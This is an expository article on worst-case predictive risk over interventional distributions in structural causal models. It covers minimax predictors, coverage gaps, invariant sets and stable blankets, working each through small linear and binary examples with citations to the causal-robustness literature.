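# Worst-case risk over interventional distributions, and the error left by unobserved environments

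## What is worst-case risk over interventional distributions?

A predictor guesses an outcome from measured quantities called covariates. The data it receives in use often come from a different probability distribution than the data used to choose it, although the usual theory of machine learning assumes that the two distributions are the same. Worst-case risk is the predictor's largest expected loss over a set of distributions it might face. When the distributions are interventional, the set comes from a causal model. It contains the distributions that arise when the mechanisms behind some of the covariates change and every other mechanism, including the outcome's, stays the same.

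*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer who predicts the probability of a claim from the car's colour and number of safety features. Both covariates correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer who learns the formula can choose a car of another colour, which lowers the predicted probability and the premium but leaves the true probability of a claim unchanged. An insurer who wants a guarantee before publishing the formula has to work out how large the prediction error could become over all the changes that customers can make.

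### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a list of assignments, one for each variable. Each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term that is independent of the other noise terms. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and here it never contains a cycle. One samples from the model by drawing the noise terms and then computing the variables in causal order. The joint distribution of the variables is the distribution of these samples.

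A model with three variables is enough for most of the questions about worst-case risk:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2 + A.$$

The noises $N_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The term $A$ is independent of them, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, so $X_1$ is a cause of the outcome $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. When $s^2 = 0$, $A$ is zero and the model is undisturbed.

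The sign $:=$ replaces the equals sign because an assignment works in one direction only. Suppose the noises are Gaussian. If we observe only that $X_2 = 7$ in the undisturbed model, we should expect $Y$ to be about 4.7, since $Y$ has covariance 2 with $X_2$ and $X_2$ has variance 3. If we instead force $X_2$ to equal 7, we learn nothing about $Y$, and its expected value stays at 0.

An intervention replaces one or more assignments and keeps the others, and the resulting distribution is called an interventional distribution. A hard intervention forces a value by replacing the assignment with a constant, as in $X_2 := 7$. A randomised intervention replaces the assignment with a fresh random draw, independent of the variable's former causes. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without cutting it off from them, as in $X_2 := \tfrac{1}{2}Y + N_2$. A shift intervention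 keeps the original assignment and adds a constant or a random quantity to it. The term $A$ in the three-variable model is a shift intervention on $X_2$, and $s^2$ measures its strength.

All of this assumes that, in the real world, one can replace a single assignment and leave the rest intact. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, note that this principle is called invariance, autonomy or modularity. Their framework allows for unobserved variables $H$ that influence both the covariates and the outcome $Y$. An intervention on the covariates then preserves the conditional distribution of $Y$ given the covariates and $H$ together, but it can change the distribution of $Y$ given the covariates alone, which are all that a predictor can use.

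### Environments and the minimax problem

An environment is a condition under which data arise. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives two examples. An analyst may have data from ten countries and want to predict in all the others, or may have economic records up to today, divided into blocks of time, and want to predict in future periods. In both cases, the analyst has data from only a small fraction of the environments that matter. The causal approach models each environment as one interventional distribution. This is a strong assumption, because two countries might differ in ways that replacing covariate mechanisms cannot reproduce.

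Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of all environments considered possible and $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ for the training environments, the finite subset from which data are available. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected squared error there,

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

Its worst-case risk is $R(f) = \sup_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(f)$, where the supremum is the smallest number that none of the risks exceeds (the maximum, if one environment attains it). The minimax problem is to find the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk:

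$$\min_f \; \sup_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(f).$$

As Christiansen and colleagues point out, the problem need not have a solution, and a solution need not be unique.

Averaging risk over environments is less pessimistic than taking the worst case, but it requires a probability for every environment, and these probabilities are guesswork for environments with no data. The worst case is also useful in the insurer example because customers who react to the formula have their own aims, which the insurer may not know. Kühne and colleagues note that the worst-case risk over the interventions open to these customers is an upper bound on the insurer's risk, whatever their aims are. The drawback is that a single extreme environment, which may never occur, can determine the choice of predictor.

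In the three-variable model one can write the risk down exactly. Take the predictor

$$f_b(X) = (1-b)X_1 + bX_2,$$

where $b$ is the weight on the effect $X_2$. Substituting the assignment of $X_2$ gives the prediction error

$$Y - (1-b)X_1 - b(Y + N_2 + A) = (1-b)(Y - X_1) - b(N_2 + A) = (1-b)N_Y - b(N_2 + A).$$

The three random terms are independent with mean zero, so their variances add up:

$$R_s(b) = (1-b)^2 + b^2(1+s^2).$$

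Restricting the two weights to sum to 1 does not raise the lowest worst-case risk that a linear predictor without an intercept can achieve. If the weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ do not sum to 1, the error contains the additional term $(1-a_1-a_2)N_1$, which adds $(1-a_1-a_2)^2$ to the risk in every environment.

The part $N_Y$ of $Y$ appears in $X_2$ but not in $X_1$. A larger $b$ recovers more of $N_Y$, but it also adds more of the noise $N_2$ and the shift $A$ to the prediction. In a single environment with known $s^2$, the best weight is $b = 1/(2+s^2)$, which gives a risk of $(1+s^2)/(2+s^2)$.

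| Weight $b$ on $X_2$ | Risk at $s^2=0$ | Risk at $s^2=3$ | Risk at $s^2=99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 25.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 100 |

The weight $b=0.5$ has the lowest risk in the undisturbed environment, half that of the causal predictor, $b=0$, which uses only the direct cause. At $s^2=99$, the risk of $b=0.5$ is about 25 times that of the causal predictor. If $s^2$ has no upper limit, every weight except $b=0$ has infinite worst-case risk.

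### Where the objective came from

*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first formalising the claim that a model which predicts a variable from its direct causes is invariant under interventions on the other variables. Bühlmann dates the observation to 1943 and adds that almost nobody considered the reverse inference, from observed invariance to causes, until Peters and colleagues took it up in 2016.

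Meanwhile, robustness to changes in distribution had become its own subject in optimisation and statistics. Meinshausen (2018) connected it with causality in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*. *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025) cites that paper, among others, for the view that distributional robustness amounts to robustness against interventions on an SCM.

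A year later, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, stated the objective in the form that many machine-learning researchers now use. They define out-of-distribution risk as the maximum of $R_e(f)$ over all environments, including those used for training. Invariant risk minimization searches for a representation of the data on which one predictor is optimal in every training environment. In "all environments" they include hypothetical conditions as well as observable ones, and they mention an environment in which someone has switched off the Sun.

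### How a causal graph generates the set

The graph defines this broad set precisely enough to calculate with. An additional node $E$, the environment node, indicates which environment the data come from. No arrow points into $E$. An arrow from $E$ to a covariate means that the covariate's mechanism may differ between environments. Without such an arrow, the mechanism must be the same in all of them. In the three-variable model, the only arrow from $E$ is $E \to X_2$. Conditioning on $E = e$ gives the distribution of covariates and outcome in environment $e$, and letting $e$ range over all permitted values gives the whole set.

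The arrows determine which mechanisms can change, but not how far. If $E \to X_2$ permits any replacement of the mechanism for $X_2$, the set includes hard interventions that set $X_2$ to a million. If it permits only shifts with $s^2 \le 99$, the set is much smaller, and a different predictor may be optimal. Kühne and colleagues also allow an intervened covariate to depend on variables that did not influence it during training, provided that the analyst has listed them as permitted inputs and the graph stays free of cycles. There can therefore be more possible environments after deployment than the training model could have produced.

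The arrow $E \to Y$ is forbidden. If it were allowed, the outcome's assignment in the three-variable model could become $Y := X_1 + N_Y + c$, where $c$ is constant within each environment but varies between them. The prediction error of $f_b$ would then be $(1-b)(N_Y + c) - b(N_2 + A)$. Setting $b=1$ removes $c$, because $X_2$ also shifts by $c$, but only $b=0$ removes $A$. Since no weight removes both, every predictor of this form has infinite worst-case risk if both $c$ and $s^2$ can grow without limit, and the minimax problem no longer distinguishes between them.

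Authors differ slightly on which environments they allow. Bühlmann requires that the environment neither act directly on the outcome nor alter the mechanism from the covariates to the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues are slightly more lenient and let the variance of the outcome's noise differ between environments within a finite range. Either condition can fail in practice. If an insurer changed its definition of a claim, the change would act on $Y$ directly, and a guarantee that assumes no arrow $E \to Y$ would not apply.

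A set of covariates is invariant if the conditional distribution of the outcome given those covariates is the same in every environment. With no arrow from the environment into $Y$ and no hidden common causes, the direct causes of $Y$ form an invariant set. In the three-variable model, $\{X_1\}$ is invariant, but $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is not, because the best weight on $X_2$ is $1/(2+s^2)$, which changes with the environment. An invariant set can still predict poorly. The empty set is also invariant here, because the distribution of $Y$ is the same in every environment, but predicting with no covariates means always guessing 0, which gives a risk of 2.

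Ordinary regression does not favor invariant sets. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a close relative of the three-variable model in which $X_1$ and the noise of $Y$ share a variance $\sigma^2$ that differs between environments, while $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. A least-squares fit on both covariates gives the effect, $X_2$, a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. This weight is 0.91 and 0.95 in their two training environments, where $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, so the cause, $X_1$, gets less than a tenth of the weight in each.

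### Interventional sets and balls of distributions

Most work on distributional robustness does not use a graph. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of that field, uses the term "ambiguity set" for the family of distributions over which one takes the worst case. One classic ambiguity set contains every distribution whose moments, such as the mean and the variance, satisfy stated conditions. Another, which Christiansen and colleagues describe as typical, is a ball containing all distributions whose distance from the training distribution is at most some radius $\rho$. The distance may be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike a Kullback–Leibler ball, a Wasserstein ball can contain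 distributions that put mass where the training distribution has none.

An analyst can define a ball by choosing a radius, without any causal knowledge. But the radius limits only the size of a shift, whatever its kind. Avery and colleagues argue that such sets include implausible shifts, such as negative ages or very large changes in the outcome given the covariates, and that the resulting predictions and policies are overly conservative.

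We can quantify this complaint with the three-variable model. Let the noises and $A$ be Gaussian, and let the undisturbed model be the training distribution. A shift of variance $s^2$ on $X_2$ has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(s^2 - \ln(1+s^2)\big)$ from the training distribution, which is 0.81 for $s^2 = 3$. Adding a constant $c$ to the outcome's own assignment gives a divergence of $c^2/2$. A ball just large enough to contain the shift with $s^2 = 3$ therefore also contains the distribution in which $Y := X_1 + N_Y + 1.27$. The causal predictor has a risk of 2.61 under that distribution, although its risk is 1 in every environment that the graph allows. For $s^2 = 99$ the radius has to be 47, and the ball then includes a shift of the outcome by 9.7 standard deviations of its noise. An analyst who knows that only the mechanism of $X_2$ can change would be guarding against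 events that this knowledge rules out.

Interventional sets extend far from the training distribution in some directions and not at all in others. Christiansen and colleagues stress that a predictor can therefore perform well on test distributions that are far from the training distribution by any common metric.

*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) acknowledges that causal methods let domain experts specify realistic shifts precisely, but argues that the resulting models guard against shifts of unlimited size, which are unlikely in practice, and perform worse on average as a result. This objection is more about the strength of the interventions than the use of a graph, and several papers address it by limiting the shifts. Thams and Oberst (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe changes in a causal mechanism with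 a few parameters, bound those parameters, and search the bounded set for the shift that raises the loss most. Avery and colleagues bound the coefficients, intercepts and noise terms of the assignments. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, bound the second moments of the shift by a multiple of what appears in the training environments.

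In the last two cases, these limits come from the training data. Avery and colleagues, for instance, fit the assignments to subsets of the data and take the smallest and largest coefficients as the limits. Such a set describes shifts like those that have already occurred, and a predictor that is optimal over it has no guarantee for environments outside it.

### Splitting the error into two parts

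The worst case over all environments is the target, and the training environments are what the analyst has. Let $R_{tr}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(f)$ be the training worst-case risk. Write $R^*$ for the smallest worst-case risk that any predictor attains and $R^*_{tr}$ for the smallest training worst-case risk. For a fitted predictor $\hat f$, adding and subtracting terms gives

$$R(\hat f) - R^* = \big[R(\hat f) - R_{tr}(\hat f)\big] + \big[R_{tr}(\hat f) - R^*_{tr}\big] - \big[R^* - R^*_{tr}\big].$$

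The left side is the excess worst-case risk: how much worse $\hat f$ does than the best possible predictor, each judged in its own worst environment. The first bracket on the right is the coverage gap of $\hat f$, and the second is its excess training worst-case risk. The third bracket cannot be negative. Since $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is a subset of $\mathcal{E}$, every predictor has $R_{tr}(f) \le R(f)$, and so the smallest training value cannot exceed the smallest overall value. Dropping that bracket leaves the bound

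$$R(\hat f) - R^* \;\le\; \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R_{tr}(\hat f)}_{\text{coverage gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{R_{tr}(\hat f) - R^*_{tr}}_{\text{excess training worst-case risk}}.$$

In *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) study the coverage gap for classifiers, which they call the out-of-distribution generalisation error.

Suppose the training environments of the three-variable model are $s^2=0$ and $s^2=3$, and $\mathcal{E}$ contains every $s^2$ from 0 to 99. For any $b$, the risk is highest at the largest $s^2$, so the training worst-case risk is $(1-b)^2 + 4b^2$, which equals $0.8 + 5(b-0.2)^2$ and is smallest at $b=0.2$. The worst-case risk over $\mathcal{E}$ is $(1-b)^2 + 100b^2$, which has a minimum of about 0.99 at $b = 1/101$. The coverage gap is the difference between the two risks, $96b^2$.

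| Fitted weight $b$ | Coverage gap | Excess training worst-case risk | Sum (the bound) | Excess worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 2.16 | 0.01 | 2.17 | 1.98 |
| 0.20 | 3.84 | 0 | 3.84 | 3.65 |
| 0.25 | 6.00 | 0.01 | 6.01 | 5.82 |

If the analyst minimises the training worst-case risk and collects more and more records from the same two environments, the fitted weight approaches 0.2, with an error that typically falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ records per environment. The excess training worst-case risk is quadratic in that error, so it falls in proportion to $1/n$. The coverage gap instead settles at 3.84, and an analyst whose fitted weight starts at 0.15 will see the total error grow as the data accumulate. More records from $s^2=0$ and $s^2=3$ make the risk estimates in those two environments more precise, but the gap depends on the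 risk at $s^2=99$, where there are no records. Adding a single environment with $s^2=50$ would help more than any number of additional records from the first two, because it would lower the best training weight to $1/52$ and the coverage gap to 0.02.

The causal predictor, in the first row of the table, is within 0.01 of the best worst-case risk. Yet it has the largest excess training worst-case risk of the four, because it gives up an advantage that exists only under weak shifts. An analyst who judged the candidates by the training environments alone would therefore rank it last. A small coverage gap does not guarantee a low worst-case risk either, since the predictor that always guesses 0 has a gap of zero but a risk of 2 in every environment.

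Bounding the gap in advance requires inferring something about the missing distributions from the training ones. This can be impossible, because different causal models can produce the same training distribution but different distributions under an intervention. Christiansen and colleagues therefore say that a problem admits "distribution generalization" only if, for any tolerance, there is a single predictor whose worst-case risk is within that tolerance of the lowest achievable in every model that fits the training distribution. Ye and colleagues describe a case where the inference fails completely, in which the task is to distinguish images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. In every training environment the zeros have a red background and the ones a blue background, and in every other environment the colours are swapped. A classifier that uses shape and a classifier that uses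 colour both make no mistakes in training, however many images there are, but in the other environments the colour classifier gets every image wrong while the shape classifier still makes no mistakes.

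## Which predictor is best when every possible environment is known?

Suppose an analyst knows the causal model and every intervention that could occur. The minimax problem is then a calculation, with nothing to infer about missing environments. In the three-variable model, let $\mathcal{E}$ contain every shift of $X_2$ with variance between 0 and a limit $s^2$. Every weight $b$ has its highest risk at the limit, so the solution is the weight already given for that single environment:

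$$b = \frac{1}{2+s^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{1+s^2}{2+s^2}.$$

With Gaussian noise, this predictor is also the conditional mean of $Y$ given both covariates in the strongest environment, so no nonlinear predictor has a lower worst-case risk.

| Largest shift variance $s^2$ | Best weight $b$ | Worst-case risk | Risk if no shift occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
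| 8 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 99 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best predictor changes from ordinary regression in the first row to the causal predictor in the last. The right-hand column shows how the guarantee raises the risk when no shift happens. An analyst who prepares for shifts of variance 8 then has a risk of 0.82, although 0.50 was achievable.

### Three terms in the risk

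Christiansen and colleagues explain this movement with a decomposition that also holds for nonlinear models. They write the outcome as $Y := f(X) + \xi_Y$, where $f$ is the causal predictor and $\xi_Y$, with mean zero, collects the outcome's own noise and the influence of hidden variables $H$. Interventions on the covariates do not change the distribution of $\xi_Y$. For any other predictor $g$, expanding the square gives

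$$R_e(g) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\xi_Y^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[\xi_Y\,(f(X)-g(X))\big].$$

The first term is the squared distance between $g$ and the causal predictor. The second is the causal predictor's risk, which is the same in every environment. Only the third term can be negative, so a predictor can have lower risk than the causal one only if its deviation from $f$ is correlated with $\xi_Y$.

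The three-variable model has no hidden variable, but $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, which the form above does not seem to allow. Christiansen and colleagues show that one can rewrite such a model by treating the outcome's noise as the hidden variable. Here $H = N_Y$, which enters both $Y$ and $X_2$, while $f(X) = X_1$ and $\xi_Y = N_Y$. The difference between the two predictors is $f(X) - f_b(X) = -b(N_Y + N_2 + A)$, and the three terms are

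$$R_s(b) = b^2(2+s^2) + 1 - 2b.$$

The benefit of giving $X_2$ a weight $b$ is proportional to $b$, and the harm is proportional to $b^2$, so for any finite $s^2$ some small positive weight is better than none.

### When the causal predictor is a solution

Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes the covariates independent of the hidden variables. The third term is then zero. If $\mathcal{E}$ contains even one such intervention, the causal predictor is a minimax solution, however mild the other interventions are. The causal predictor has risk $\mathbb{E}[\xi_Y^2]$ in every environment. Any other predictor has at least that risk in the confounding-removing environment, because the first term is never negative. No predictor can therefore have a lower worst-case risk than the causal predictor.

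In the three-variable model, replacing $X_2$ with an independent random draw removes the confounding. If the draw has mean zero and variance 3, as $X_2$ does in the undisturbed model, an analyst who checked only the mean and variance of $X_2$ would not detect the replacement. The risk of $f_b$ becomes $1 + 4b^2$, so the weight $b = 0.5$, which has half the causal predictor's risk in the undisturbed model, now has twice the causal predictor's risk. A weight of 0.2 on $X_2$ is still useful under a shift of variance 3, but no nonzero weight is useful under this replacement, because it removes all dependence between $X_2$ and $Y$.

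But the causal predictor may not be the only solution. Suppose $\mathcal{E}$ contains just the undisturbed model and the hard intervention $X_2 := 0$. The predictor $X_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}X_2$ makes the same predictions as the causal predictor when $X_2 = 0$, so its risk there is also 1. In the undisturbed model its risk is $2/3$. Both predictors have a worst-case risk of 1, so the minimax criterion does not distinguish between them, even though $X_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}X_2$ has lower risk than the causal predictor in the undisturbed model.

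For linear predictors, Christiansen and colleagues prove uniqueness under a different condition, which is that the interventions can make the covariates vary without limit in every direction. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of $\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]$ must be unbounded over $\mathcal{E}$. This eigenvalue is the smallest mean square of any weighted combination of the covariates whose squared weights sum to 1. If a predictor has weights $\beta'$ instead of the causal weights $\beta$, its first term is at least $\lambda_{\min}\|\beta-\beta'\|^2$, which grows without limit. The third term can offset the first by at most a constant multiple of the first term's square root, so the total also grows without limit.

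Arbitrary shifts of all covariates satisfy this condition. The three-variable model does not, because its interventions do not change $X_1$, so the smallest eigenvalue never exceeds 1, the mean square of $X_1$. The causal predictor is still the unique linear solution when $s^2$ has no limit, because any nonzero weight on $X_2$ makes the worst-case risk infinite, and without $X_2$ the best weight on $X_1$ is 1. Variability in every direction is therefore sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

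### How far a better predictor can lie from the causal one

When neither condition holds, some other predictor may have a lower worst-case risk, but its predictions cannot be arbitrarily different. Write $D_e$ for the first term of the decomposition and $V$ for the variance of $\xi_Y$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the third term is at least $-2\sqrt{D_e V}$, so

$$R_e(g) \;\ge\; D_e + V - 2\sqrt{D_e V}.$$

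If the worst-case risk of $g$ is no higher than $V$, the worst-case risk of the causal predictor, then $D_e \le 2\sqrt{D_e V}$ and hence $D_e \le 4V$, which is the bound Christiansen and colleagues prove. The root-mean-square difference between the two predictors is therefore at most two standard deviations of $\xi_Y$ in every environment.

In the three-variable model, $V = 1$ and the bound is 4. The weights that match or beat the causal predictor run from 0 to $2/(2+s^2)$, and their largest squared distance from the causal predictor is $4/(2+s^2)$, which is at most 2. The minimax predictor lies at a squared distance of $1/(2+s^2)$. The general bound is loose here because the noise $N_2$ hides part of $N_Y$. Without $N_2$ and without shifts, $X_2$ would equal $Y$. The predictor $2X_2 - X_1$ would then have an error of $-N_Y$, the same risk as the causal predictor, and a squared distance of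 4, so no smaller bound holds in general.

Anchor regression, a method for linear models, can achieve lower worst-case risk than the causal predictor by assuming that shifts are bounded. Any such gain depends on assuming the right set of interventions. If the true set is larger, the predictor that is minimax over the assumed set can do worse than the causal predictor.

### Effects that no intervention reaches

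So far the only effect of $Y$ among the covariates has been one that interventions can change. Now add a second effect that they cannot:

$$X_3 := Y + N_3,$$

where $N_3$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance 1. No permitted intervention can make all the covariates independent of $N_Y$, because $X_3$ always contains it. The predictor $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_3$ has the error $\tfrac12 N_Y - \tfrac12 N_3$ and a risk of $1/2$ in every environment. It is as stable as the causal predictor and has half its risk.

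The set $\{X_1, X_3\}$ is an example of what Kühne and colleagues call the stable blanket. They call a covariate forbidden if it is an intervened child of $Y$, meaning it has arrows from both $Y$ and the environment node $E$, or if it is a descendant of such a child. The stable blanket contains the parents of $Y$, the children of $Y$ that are not forbidden, and the other parents of those children. The other parents are included because they help one interpret the children. If the assignment had been $X_3 := Y + W + N_3$, an analyst who knew $W$ could subtract it from $X_3$ and get a cleaner signal of $Y$.

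In any fixed environment, no predictor that avoids the forbidden variables has a lower risk than the mean of $Y$ given the stable blanket. Given the stable blanket, the other permitted covariates carry no further information about $Y$, so the mean of $Y$ given all permitted covariates equals the mean given the stable blanket, and this function is the same in every environment. Under squared loss, a conditional mean has the lowest risk of any predictor that uses the same covariates. The stable blanket therefore never does worse than the parents, which are permitted covariates because a parent of $Y$ cannot also be its descendant in an acyclic graph. Earlier work had shown only that the stable blanket has the lowest average risk among invariant sets.

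The comparison holds the environment fixed, so its result can fail when people change the environment in response to the predictor. Kühne and colleagues construct an example with two environments and a binary outcome $Y$. The loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. In the first environment, $Y$ is a fair coin flip, and both predictors have risk $1/4$. In the second, $Y$ equals 1 with probability $1/3$. There the parents give a risk of $2/9$, while the stable blanket includes an effect of $Y$ that reveals its value and gives a risk of 0. Suppose someone who knows the predictor chooses the environment that minimizes the mean squared prediction. They choose the second environment if the predictor uses the parents and the first if it uses the stable blanket. The stable-blanket predictor then has the higher risk, $1/4$ compared with $2/9$.

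This reversal cannot happen if the person wants a low or a high average prediction, even with a penalty for changing the covariates. Both predictors have the same average in each environment, the mean of $Y$, so the person's incentives are the same under both. The reversal also cannot happen if the person wants to maximise the predictor's risk, which is the worst-case problem.

### When the stable blanket is best among all predictors

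A predictor that also uses forbidden variables may still do better than the stable blanket. In the four-variable model, suppose again that shifts of $X_2$ have variance at most $s^2$. The best predictor then uses all three covariates and has a worst-case risk of $(1+s^2)/(3+2s^2)$. This is 0.33 without shifts, 0.44 for $s^2=3$ and 0.4975 for $s^2=99$, and it approaches the stable blanket's risk of 0.5 as $s^2$ grows. Ignoring $X_2$ therefore discards useful information if the set contains only mild shifts.

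Kühne and colleagues prove that the waste disappears if the interventions are strong enough. For every environment $e$ in the set, there must be another environment $e'$ with two properties:

- the covariates in the stable blanket have the same distribution in $e'$ as in $e$;
- in $e'$, the forbidden variables carry no information about $Y$ beyond what the permitted covariates already give.

The stable-blanket predictor is then the best possible predictor in $e'$, so every other predictor has at least as high a risk there. The stable-blanket predictor's risk is the same in $e'$ as in $e$, because the joint distribution of $Y$ and the stable blanket is the same in both environments. Every other predictor's worst-case risk is therefore at least the stable-blanket predictor's risk in $e$. Since this holds for every $e$, no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the stable-blanket predictor.

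A second version of the condition is easier to check. In any environment, it must be possible to replace all the intervened children of $Y$ with independent noise without changing anything else. Any child of $Y$ that lies downstream of an intervened child must also be an intervened child. The graph in the four-variable model meets this restriction because $X_2$ has no descendants, so the theorem applies if the set allows $X_2$ to be replaced with noise. Unlimited shifts also work, because Kühne and colleagues show that the strong interventions need only exist as a limit. As a practical example, they suggest a health outcome whose effects are sensor readings or self-reported questionnaires, provided that tampering with one does not alter the others.

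### A forbidden variable that remains informative

A model with three binary variables shows what goes wrong without the restriction on the graph. Let $Y$ be a fair coin flip. A measuring device has a mode $M$, and interventions can change how $M$ is set, including how it depends on $Y$. The device's reading $W$ equals $Y$ when $M = 0$. When $M = 1$, the device flips the reading with probability $p < 1/2$. The device illustrates an example that Kühne and colleagues state with abstract variables. The arrows are $E \to M$, $Y \to M$, $Y \to W$ and $M \to W$.

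Here $M$ is an intervened child of $Y$, and $W$ is a descendant of $M$, so both are forbidden. Since $Y$ has no parents, the stable blanket is empty. The stable-blanket predictor always gives a probability of $1/2$ and has a Brier risk of $1/4$.

A better classifier takes the reading at face value when $M = 0$. When $M = 1$, it predicts the probability $1-p$ after a reading of 1 and $p$ after a reading of 0. Its error is zero in the first mode. In the second mode the reading is right with probability $1-p$, which gives a squared error of $p^2$, and wrong with probability $p$, which gives $(1-p)^2$. The total is

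$$R_e = \mathbb{P}_e(M=1)\,\big[(1-p)p^2 + p(1-p)^2\big] = \mathbb{P}_e(M=1)\;p(1-p) \;\le\; p(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.1$ the worst-case risk is 0.09, a little over a third of $1/4$.

This classifier is not based on an invariant set, because the distribution of $Y$ given $M$ and $W$ changes between environments. For example, the mode alone determines the outcome when $M$ copies $Y$, but is uninformative when $M$ is random. The classifier still has low risk in every environment because no intervention on $M$ can stop $Y$ from influencing $W$. No permitted intervention is stronger than replacing $M$ with independent noise, and even then the reading is right at least a fraction $1-p$ of the time.

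For regression with squared loss, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the restriction admits mechanisms for which the stable blanket is not minimax. But every graph also admits mechanisms for which it is minimax, for instance when $Y$ is an exact function of its parents. When the restriction fails, the graph alone therefore doesn't determine whether the stable blanket is minimax, and one also has to know how strongly each variable depends on the others.

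### A guarantee for every invariant set

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves that for any invariant set $S$, the mean of $Y$ given $X_S$ is a minimax predictor. This older theorem needs no graph and no strong interventions, but it doesn't make the conditions above unnecessary, because its worst case is over a set of distributions that depends on $S$. That set contains every distribution that has the same conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ and meets a technical requirement on densities. It always includes distributions in which the remaining covariates are pure noise, and under those no predictor can do better than one that uses $X_S$ alone.

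The four-variable model has at least three invariant sets, and the theorem applies to each.

| Invariant set | Predictor | Risk | What all distributions in the family share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | the distribution of $Y$ |
| $\{X_1\}$ | $X_1$ | 1 | the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ |
| $\{X_1, X_3\}$ | $\tfrac12(X_1+X_3)$ | 0.5 | the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ and $X_3$ |

Each predictor, including the one that always guesses 0, is minimax over its own family. The theorem does not rank them, because the three worst cases are taken over different sets of distributions. The first family, for example, includes distributions in which $X_1$ is unrelated to $Y$, which no intervention on $X_2$ could produce. Kühne and colleagues therefore object that the predictor may guard against shifts that cannot occur, and that the theorem does not show which invariant set to use. In their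 own results, they fix the set of distributions first and then compare predictors over it, which requires further assumptions.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also show that predicting from an invariant set can reduce average risk as well as worst-case risk. In their example, one covariate is an effect of $Y$, assigned as $\gamma Y$ plus noise, and the coefficient $\gamma$ varies randomly across environments. If $\gamma$ has mean zero, least squares on the pooled training data has a higher expected risk in a new environment than the predictor that ignores the effect. If the mean is not zero, the same holds when $\gamma$ varies enough.

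A simple case in the three-variable model makes this plausible. Suppose $X_2 := Y + N_2$ in one environment and $X_2 := -Y + N_2$ in another. For a linear predictor with weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, the average of the two risks is $1 + (1-a_1)^2 + 3a_2^2$, which the causal weights $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$ minimise. These weights have the same risk in both environments, and the worst case is never below the average, so they are also the minimax linear solution. Neither environment removes confounding, and $X_2$ helps predict $Y$ in both, but its relationship to $Y$ changes sign, so a predictor that relies on the relationship learned in the first environment is wrong in the second.

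### Why more stable information can raise the worst-case risk

The question of which invariant information to use is the subject of Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*. They divide the covariates into mutable ones, whose mechanisms may change, and stable ones, whose mechanisms may not. For any subset $S'$ of the stable covariates they consider the predictor

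$$f_{S'}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_{S'} = x_{S'},\, \mathrm{do}(X_M = x_M)\big],$$

where $M$ now denotes the mutable covariates and "do" means that an intervention has set them to their observed values. The predictor may use these values to interpret the stable covariates, but it does not treat them as evidence about $Y$. The classifier for the measuring device has exactly this form: it uses the mode to decide how far to trust the reading. Predictors like it are the same function in every environment, even where the covariates they use are not an invariant set in the ordinary sense.

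The full stable set contains the most stable information, and Liu and colleagues prove that it is best provided that $Y$ has no arrow to a descendant of its mutable children, other than to those children themselves. Kühne and colleagues arrived at the same restriction on the graph. When it holds, one can rewrite the "do" expression as an ordinary conditional mean, and the argument of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applies, so there is an environment in which every rival has a higher risk. When the restriction fails, the expression cannot be rewritten this way and such an environment need not exist. Liu and colleagues prove that with three binary variables, using the stable covariate can then give a higher worst-case risk than ignoring it.

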